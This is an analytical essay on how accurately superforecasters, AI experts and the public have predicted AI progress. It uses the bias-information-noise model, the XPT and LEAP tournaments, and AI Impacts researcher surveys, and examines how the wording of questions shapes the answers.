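Roughly 20% of the questions resolved "yes", which meant a change from the status quo. A bias of 0.36 means that untrained people judged as though this base rate were 32%, and a bias of −0.09 means that superforecasters judged as though it were 18%. Noise made the largest difference. According to the formula, about two thirds of an untrained person's forecasts would fall between 2% and 79%. With the same information but no bias or noise, they would fall between 4% and 37%.

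These results changed the usual view of superforecasters. Earlier work, including some by the same researchers, had emphasized their skill at picking up subtle clues that others miss. In this analysis, their having more information than untrained people accounts for the smallest part of their advantage, and the lower noise in their judgments accounts for the largest.

The percentages are shares of the score the model predicts, not the score people actually got. Putting the average estimates into the formula gives about 0.245 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, compared with actual scores of 0.19 and 0.08. The model reproduces the difference between the groups well (0.115 against 0.11) but makes both look less accurate than they were. The three contributions add up to a 47% improvement in the modeled score, whereas the actual improvement was nearly 60%.

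Satopää and colleagues also compared untrained individuals with an imaginary group that forecasts perfectly. Noise accounts for 54.7% of the difference in accuracy, bias for 24.5% and information for 20.2%, and they conclude that eliminating noise would cut the error by roughly half. The 54.7% is again a Shapley share, so it includes the benefit of removing noise from people who have already become better informed. Removing only the noise would lower the modeled score from 0.245 to about 0.15, or by 40%, while removing only the bias would lower it to 0.21. Noise is the largest problem for this group by either measure.

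The difference in bias is much less certain than the difference in noise. The model estimates that superforecasters' bias is smaller in absolute value by 0.25, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.51, and gives a 90% probability that they are the less biased group. This uncertainty probably arises because 140 outcomes are too few to estimate the base rate precisely; its interval runs from about 14% to 28%. If the true rate is 28%, the untrained group's bias is about 0.11 and the superforecasters' is about −0.34, which would make superforecasters the more biased group. If it is 14%, the biases are 0.61 and 0.16. Whatever the true rate, untrained people expect more change than superforecasters do, by about 0.45.

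Superforecasters' low noise also partly reflects how the project chose them, since a very noisy forecaster was unlikely to have qualified. They worked in teams, so comparing them with people who worked alone does not separate the effects of talent and teamwork.

The project's random assignments are better evidence of what causes improvement. Some people were randomly assigned a tutorial, intended to reduce bias, that taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Among people working alone, it lowered noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left bias (0.46 and 0.45) and information (0.34 in both groups) practically unchanged. Putting trained people into teams, where they could question one another's forecasts, improved all three components. Noise fell from 0.77 to 0.54, bias fell from 0.42 to 0.31, and information rose from 0.31 to 0.45.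 The gains were smaller than the gap between untrained people and superforecasters, but the reduction in noise again contributed most to them.

All these figures are for forecasts made a month ahead. When Satopää and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the last 60 days before the outcome, teamwork reduced bias more at the longer horizons and added more information at the shorter ones. About ten days before the outcome, superforecasters were briefly more biased than ordinary trained teams, because their average forecast had dropped below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were gambling on forecasts of 0 to come first. The study provides no evidence about horizons of several years, which are typical of AI forecasts. The larger role of bias at 60 days is a reason not to assume that noise also dominates at those longer horizons.

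### What AI questions would do to the assumptions

No one appears to have published a fit of the BIN model to forecasts about AI. BINtools is free and can analyze two groups, one group or even one person, so the obstacle is more likely a shortage of resolved questions than the software. The Good Judgment Project comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, while the XPT has only 38 resolved questions, many of them about energy or weapons. With 38 independent questions and a base rate of 20%, the uncertainty about the base rate alone would be roughly ±0.45 in probits, which is more than the untrained individuals' entire bias. Recruiting more forecasters would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the number of outcomes.

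There are even fewer questions about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute lists four AI benchmarks in the XPT, and AI did better than participants expected on all four. This suggests that participants tended to underestimate AI progress. But if an analyst turned these results into four yes-or-no questions that all came out "yes", the BIN model could not estimate information, because there would be no failed milestones for comparison. The estimated base rate would also approach 100%, and any lower forecast would look biased.

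An analyst could get more questions by asking about many thresholds and deadlines, but the model requires independent questions, and these would be related. Mayland's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 concern the same mathematical breakthrough, and one advance in training methods could settle a dozen benchmark questions at once. The Good Judgment Project's questions ranged from bond yields to Ebola to Arctic sea ice. The average correlation between people's forecasts on different questions was only 0.12, and 97% of the correlations were within a range that simulations had shown to be harmless. On a set of closely related AI questions, the model's credible intervals would probably be too narrow.

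The model also needs a single base rate. "Change from the status quo" is a loose category, but it gave the geopolitical questions a common meaning. For AI milestones, the base rate depends on how hard the question writers make them. Questions from 2022 and 2026 would have the same base rate only if the writers had raised their thresholds about as fast as AI improved. A forecaster's apparent bias could change from one year to the next because the writers had misjudged how fast AI was improving.

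The model also assumes that the members of a group are exchangeable, meaning that they may give different forecasts but all have the same expected bias, information and noise. LEAP's experts come from several professions, which may well lean in different directions. Suppose half of a panel has a bias of +0.5 and the other half −0.5. The model would estimate the panel's bias as zero and add about 0.25 to its noise, which is nearly as much as the total noise it estimates for superforecasters. The same happens if everyone on a panel has a bias of +0.5 on half of the questions and −0.5 on the rest. This could easily occur with the XPT's resolved questions, because the errors on AI and climate technology were in opposite directions.

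An analyst who knew which divisions to look for could reveal such patterns by fitting separate models to computer scientists and economists, or to AI and climate questions. Current methods cannot estimate separate values for every member of a panel in one model, because the estimates would have to obey logical limits on how much information members can hold and share. For example, if two people each hold more than half of all the information about an event, they must have some of it in common.

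Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that systematic effects missing from the model may end up in its noise term. They argue that this is unlikely to explain their main result, because several different treatments reduced noise and the method worked on simulated data. Their argument is fairly strong for comparing two groups that answer the same questions, but weaker for estimating the absolute amount of noise in one group. It would also be weaker for a diverse panel of AI experts than for the tournament's volunteers.

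The model also counts overconfidence as noise, even when it is entirely predictable. Suppose a forecaster with information of 0.2 and no noise begins to treat every clue as twice as strong as it is. The readings now lie twice as far from their mean, so their covariance with Z\* doubles to 0.4 and their variance quadruples from 0.2 to 0.8. The model therefore estimates both information and noise at 0.4, although nothing about this person's judgment is random. Moving every forecast closer to the base rate would remove the error, but asking the forecaster again or averaging several people who exaggerate the same clues would not.

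The model cannot be fitted to forecasts of a unique event such as human extinction, but those forecasts still give some evidence of noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a study of ways to combine forecasts, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) point out that very wide disagreement is possible only if there is some noise, so an analyst can put a lower limit on noise from a single question. Their method for this leaves out bias, so if AI specialists and superforecasters disagree because the two groups lean in different directions, it would count that disagreement as noise too.

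### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have used the BIN model to study forecasts made by AI systems, rather than forecasts about AI. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained five copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy according to a different scoring rule. All five rules favor honest forecasts, so in theory the choice of rule should not matter.

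On 965 new questions, the copy rewarded by the Brier score and the copy rewarded by the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, were almost equally accurate. Their Brier scores were 0.1648 and 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. But the BIN model attributes their gains to different causes:

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
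| Brier score | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic score | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

The figures are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score as the BIN model estimates it. Turtel and colleagues then trained three copies with each of these two rewards. This time the logarithmic reward did slightly better on the Brier score, but again the Brier reward produced more information and the logarithmic reward produced less noise. They tested only one language model on one set of questions, so other models might respond differently.

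Bias reduction was the largest part of the gain under both rewards, whereas noise reduction was the largest part among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers. The training data may explain the difference. The answer was "yes" for 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, so a system that learned only this rate would lose much of its bias. Forecasters of AI progress have no comparable supply of past questions with a stable base rate to learn from.

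## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

XPT participants made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and AI went on to beat their expectations on all four of the resolved questions about AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems reached:

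| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal by July 2025 in a contest for secondary-school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |
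| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, but neither group reached 50% on any test.

### What the probabilities measure

For a yes-or-no event, the probability assigned to the outcome is the forecast if the event happens, and 100% minus the forecast if it does not. These questions were about a test score or a year, which could take many values, so hardly anyone would give one exact score more than a tiny probability. The figures therefore make sense only as the chance of progress at least as fast as what followed, meaning a score that high or higher, or a gold medal that early or earlier. Superforecasters who gave 2.3% to the Olympiad result thought there was a 97.7% chance that AI would take longer.

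Forecasters with no directional bias should see AI progress exceed their median forecast about half the time. If their ranges are also the right width, these figures should average 50% over many questions. On four independent questions, such a group would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25. The four tests are related, so averages this low would be less rare than this. Even so, both groups probably expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' bias looks stronger.

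The probability a person gives to an outcome depends on both their best guess and how sure they are of it, so a low probability doesn't always mean a large error. Suppose two people both expect an AI system to score 60 points, and it scores 70. One was 90% sure the score would be between 50 and 70, and the other was 90% sure it would be between 30 and 90. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the first person gave a 5% chance to a score of 70 or more and the second gave 29%, although their best guesses were equally wrong. The experts' higher probabilities could therefore come from higher best guesses, wider ranges, or both.

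The AI systems that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. Several AI systems improved on that result in July 2026 with a perfect score of 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Climate technology and the pull of the status quo

Despite the experts' advantage on AI, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. (Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.)

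Part of the explanation may be that experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where progress was slower than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts predicted more change than superforecasters on both the climate questions and the AI tests, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

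Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but they expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards the status quo. If they have a bias, it seems to be specific to AI, or perhaps to fast-moving software as opposed to industrial plants, though two climate questions are limited evidence.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This suggests that many of them would have done better to stay closer to the status quo. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

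After a few quiet years, the no-change rule can score better on such questions than a person whose probabilities are exactly right, but this advantage may not last. The rule amounts to a forecast of 0% every time. Suppose 20 independent events each have a true chance of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats a person who correctly says 5%. If exactly one happens, the rule's average Brier score is 0.05 and the person's is slightly better at 0.0475.

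People can also do worse than the no-change rule without any directional bias, if some guess too high and others too low. The median of participants' forecasts did slightly better than the rule, though the evidence for this is weak, so scatter between people was probably part of the problem. The no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI tests, because scores rose so much.

### How LEAP works

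LEAP provides a newer and larger set of AI questions. Its organisers survey a panel on a different theme each month. From August 18 to September 15, 2025, they surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

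On questions about quantities, panelists give three numbers: a middle estimate, a low one they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high one they think has a 25% chance of being too low. A headline such as "the median expert expects 75%" refers to the median of the panelists' middle estimates. Panelists also explain their answers in writing. Murphy and colleagues found that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

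The four kinds of expert also differed only slightly, and few of the differences were statistically significant. This partly addresses the worry that a mixed panel might contain professions with opposite biases, which the BIN model would misclassify as noise. Individual experts could still have strong biases unrelated to their profession.

In some LEAP questions, panelists forecast the panel's own future opinion. The organisers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. The organisers first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, then corrected the text after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that panelists had not given a probability. An expert could be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still answer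 23%, because some colleagues will choose a different scenario.

### LEAP's first outcomes

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who writes about AI, reviewed the early outcomes. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines Todd's figures with LEAP's own.

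| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
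| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solved one in September 2026 |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, only 23% of the experts had a middle estimate of 90% or more for the 2030 score, and AI passed 90% four years early. Todd expected faster progress than most panelists but forecast a score of only 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

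The size of the miss on LiveCodeBench Pro is harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's post may help explain the gap. The hard section contained just 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 53% is eight. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems. Experts clearly expected too little progress, but the size of their error is less certain because each extra problem solved raises the score by almost seven points.

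METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI system succeeds four times out of five. It was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes three days before the survey closed. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the forecasts of the other two groups. Todd, who had forecast six hours, judged in October that his forecast was on track.

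The organisers may have caused part of the error on work assisted by AI. They showed panelists a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of a study of how much Americans use AI at work. The study's estimate was later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and LEAP now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% were therefore expecting the share to double. If the 5.7% for the end of 2025 belongs to the revised series, the share grew by only about 40%, and these panelists overestimated the growth while underestimating the level. An analyst who looked only at the final numbers would count this as another case of people underestimating AI progress.

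### The Millennium Prize question

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved a second Millennium Prize Problem, the Riemann hypothesis. A year earlier the median expert had put the chance of even one such result by 2030 at 20%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so no group as a whole expected this, although a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more.

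In the reasons that LEAP published, many panelists with low forecasts said the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI systems could not produce. They also used a base rate, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. Panelists with high forecasts tended to cite Hassabis's remark or say that mathematics suits AI because proofs can be checked. What has happened since fits the second group's view of the mathematics better.

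It is less clear that they will favor it on the question as worded. As many low forecasters pointed out, the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait makes a "yes" for 2027 very unlikely. The 2030 question could resolve either way. A two-year wait from September 2026 would end well before the deadline, but the only prize so far came more than seven years after the solution appeared. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027 and calls this "woefully off". That is fair as a judgment about mathematics, but the question may well resolve "no", which would give the forecast a Brier score of 0.0049.

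### The risk in counting early

Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes an analyst more likely to conclude that forecasters underestimated progress. If someone forecasts a score of 50% for the end of December, a score of 60% in July already shows that the forecast was too low, but a score of 40% doesn't show that it was too high, because the score could still rise in the remaining five months. Suppose half of a panel's year-end forecasts will turn out too low and half too high. An analyst checking in October may find several that were too low but can't yet identify any that were too high.

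The timing of Todd's comparison, ten weeks before the end of 2026, particularly affects the revenue figures. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high, but it could not count as a miss in October. So far, LEAP's 2030 forecasts for electricity use, self-driving taxis and investment can also be proved too low but not too high. Early counting does not explain the FrontierMath result, because an unbiased panel would see some of its forecasts beaten early, but rarely a middle estimate for 2030 beaten in 2026.

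Todd suggests two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. Todd had also forecast test scores by adding points, when the scores were growing by something closer to a constant multiple. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. This pattern must break down as scores approach 100%, but while scores are low, someone who adds points will repeatedly forecast too little progress. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since.

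### Superforecasters overtake the experts

On all four AI tests in the XPT, superforecasters assigned lower probabilities than experts to the progress that followed. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters still expected slightly less progress than experts overall, with a few exceptions. For example, the median superforecaster predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the median expert predicted 25%.

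By the spring of 2026, the order had reversed on some central questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence roughly as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost. Assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These differences are small, and nobody knows yet which group is closer.

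Among people who took part in both the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, superforecasters changed their answers the most. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half. A directional bias measured in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how the same kind of forecaster will err in 2026.

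These averages leave out large individual changes in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Some of them no doubt had good reasons, but news about AI would have to be very ambiguous to justify such large changes in opposite directions, so some of the change is probably occasion noise.

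### Forecasts that were about right, or too high

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP and employment by now, and according to Todd, it hasn't. Shifting every forecast towards larger and earlier effects would have made these forecasts less accurate.

People who already expected fast progress also forecast several benchmark results accurately. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The median was also almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research,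 but somewhat too low for a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and well too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual). It was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

The same people badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. This was again partly due to an outdated starting value, because the organisers gave $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion. Public concern rose much less than they expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. One participant, writing on the blog Planned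 Obsolescence, reported being somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

An older record comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there about AI progress and analyzed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). For each question, the analyst recorded where the true value fell in Metaculus's predicted range, reversing the scale when a lower number meant faster progress. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value would fall in the upper half of the range as often as in the lower half, and over all 69 questions it roughly did.

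Within this overall balance, Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators may also have been slightly too high, but that could have been chance. The questions about computing power and papers are weak measures of AI progress, because some concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions came due before or very soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the record is more of historical interest than a guide to current forecasts. Still, the benchmark errors are in the same direction as those in the XPT and LEAP, while the possible economic errors don't match the later misses on revenue.

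### Ranges that are too narrow

People can also be overconfident without consistently predicting progress that is too fast or too slow. Overconfidence was one reason the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini launched an online forecasting quiz. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) observes that many people have very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier. Such people give ranges that are too narrow, so they are often surprised, but AI progress can be either slower or faster than they expected.

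A record of many forecasts can separate the two faults. The table shows where results would fall relative to people's low and high estimates (the 25th and 75th percentiles), assuming bell-shaped uncertainty. In the second and fourth rows, people's ranges are half as wide as they should be. In the third and fourth rows, their middle estimates are too low, by the same amount in both rows.

| Forecaster | Below the low estimate | Inside the range | Above the high estimate |
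|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Ranges too narrow, no lean | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| Leans towards slow progress, ranges the right width | 9% | 41% | 50% |
| Leans towards slow progress, ranges too narrow | 16% | 21% | 63% |

Ranges that are too narrow lead to misses on both sides, while directional bias leads to misses mostly on one. Todd counts three of five LEAP forecasts as inside the stated range, with AI far ahead on the other two. If these are LEAP's usual ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five results to fall inside, so the ranges look wide enough. Both misses were in the same direction, which is slight evidence of bias, but two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance.

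The Metaculus record looks more like overconfidence than directional bias. When its forecasts expected too much progress, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the second range would contain four times as many outcomes as the first. A directional bias on the questions about computing power and papers could explain some of this, but it would have to be large.

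In the XPT, AI did better than expected on all four tests, and three of the four results were in the top tenth of what superforecasters thought possible. If the forecasters' ranges had been too narrow but not biased in either direction, AI would have done much better than expected on some tests and much worse on others. The superforecasters were therefore either strongly biased towards slow progress, or more moderately biased and also overconfident. For the experts, only the Olympiad result was that extreme, and the QuALITY result was close to the middle of their range.

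## Surveys of AI researchers: question wording and changing answers

Some of the best-known forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of the same question, so the surveys show how much a forecast can depend on wording.

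### Who answers, and how the answers become one date

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. Through 2022 it used NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and invited about 20,000 people. The surveys drew 352 respondents in 2016 (21% of those invited), 738 in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the December 2024 survey, whose results came out in September 2026.

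A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Respondents received $50. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents did. The survey may therefore lean slightly towards later dates.

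*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) combines respondents' answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, which gives a probability for every year. They then average the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

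The date when the average curve reaches 50% can differ from the median of the years that people gave. Suppose three researchers think human-level AI is 50% likely within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively, and each believes that its chance of arriving is the same every year until it does. The median of their answers is 20 years and the mean is about 43, but their average curve reaches 50% after about 23 years.

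### Naming a year or naming a probability

Half the respondents to each timing question give the number of years within which they think a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to be reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The two formats are equivalent for someone with settled beliefs. A person who thinks an event is 50% likely within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about 50% and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

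The question format makes a large difference. In 2023, researchers who were asked to name a year put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. The probability format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The same thing happened with smaller milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander describes a 2016 question about when AI would be able to classify images. Researchers who named a year gave AI a 50% chance by 2020, but those asked for the probability by 2026 also said 50%.

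Alexander suspects that many respondents made up an opinion on the spot. They may have spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms without ever thinking about when machines will do everything. This fits the 2023 results, in which only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

### Every task or every occupation

The choice of definition has an even larger effect. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, each respondent was asked about only one of these, so nobody had to reconcile the two.

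| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order makes little sense because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

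The organisers told both groups of respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the extra time that adoption takes should not explain the difference if respondents followed that instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* nevertheless treats the occupations question as one about adoption, stating that full automation of labor requires "economic deployment". Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, though they point to two features of the questionnaire. The organisers told only those answering the tasks question to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, the organisers asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then about a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may well have made full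 automation seem further off.

The organisers derived a date in a third way, from respondents' estimates of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median field would reach human-level performance in 19 years. The direct questions in 2023 gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all occupations.

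AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median year. For tasks and occupations together, it gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range shows more clearly how unsure researchers are, but it does not remove directional bias caused by the question wording.

### A shared lean that looks like scatter

A wording effect is a directional bias among the people who saw that wording, but it can look like random disagreement once an analyst pools the answers. Suppose that in 2023 half of the researchers named a year and all said 17 years, while the other half gave probabilities that all implied 34. If machines outperform people at every task in 2033, the first group's forecasts are 7 years too late and the second group's are 24 years too late.

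If an analyst pools the forecasts, the average is 25.5 years, which is 15.5 years too late, and each person's forecast is 8.5 years from that average. The mean squared error is 312.5, of which 15.5² = 240.25 is squared bias and 8.5² = 72.25 is variance between people. The analyst might call that variance noise, although nobody in this example answered at random. If the organisers had used only the probability format, the variance would have been zero and the bias 24 years.

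Surveying more people reduces random error but not this kind. The margin of error around the 2023 date is narrower than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample and not to growing agreement. That margin covers chance differences in who answered. A bias shared by half the respondents is as large among 2,000 people as among 200. Using both formats averages their effects, but there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between the two answers, and in the example both are too late.

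Random assignment therefore measures how much answers differ between two wordings, but not how far either set of answers is from the truth. Comparing answers to the same wording across surveys is safer, because any constant bias from the wording cancels out. The pooled date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, less than the 17-year gap between the two formats in 2023. The organisers used both formats in both years, so a change in wording cannot explain the shift.

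### Wording and small probabilities

AI Impacts also asks about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the probability that this will ever happen gave a median of 5%, as did those asked about the next 100 years. Those asked for the probability that it will happen because people cannot control AI systems gave a median of 10%.

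The 10% median for losing control is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. But the groups differed less than their medians. About 51% of those who answered about losing control gave a high number (roughly 10% or more), compared with 47% of those who answered about AI in general. Since people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a few more respondents choosing 10% instead of 5% can double the median.

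Wording can matter far more than this for people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the XPT's organisers with college graduates. Some first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

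In its FAQ, AI Impacts doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't. If more familiarity with rare events corrected the numbers, we would expect lower ones from them. These arguments are reasonable, but AI Impacts has not reported testing the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, which would answer the question more directly.

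The 5% in these surveys is not comparable with the XPT specialists' 3% because the questions differed in wording, deadline and definition of catastrophe. The gap between the XPT's specialists and superforecasters is easier to interpret because both groups answered the same questions. Wording can explain that gap only if it affected one group more than the other.

### Forecasting an event or forecasting a vote

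Readers sometimes take the answer to one survey question as the answer to another. LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030, for example, was an expected share of the panel's votes, but readers took it as a probability. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* credits the blogger titotal with an important role in getting the report corrected.

An expert's probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of the panel they expect to choose the rapid scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and one in six to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.167 = 0.23. Another expert, who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects those shares to be 70% and 3%, would also answer 23%.

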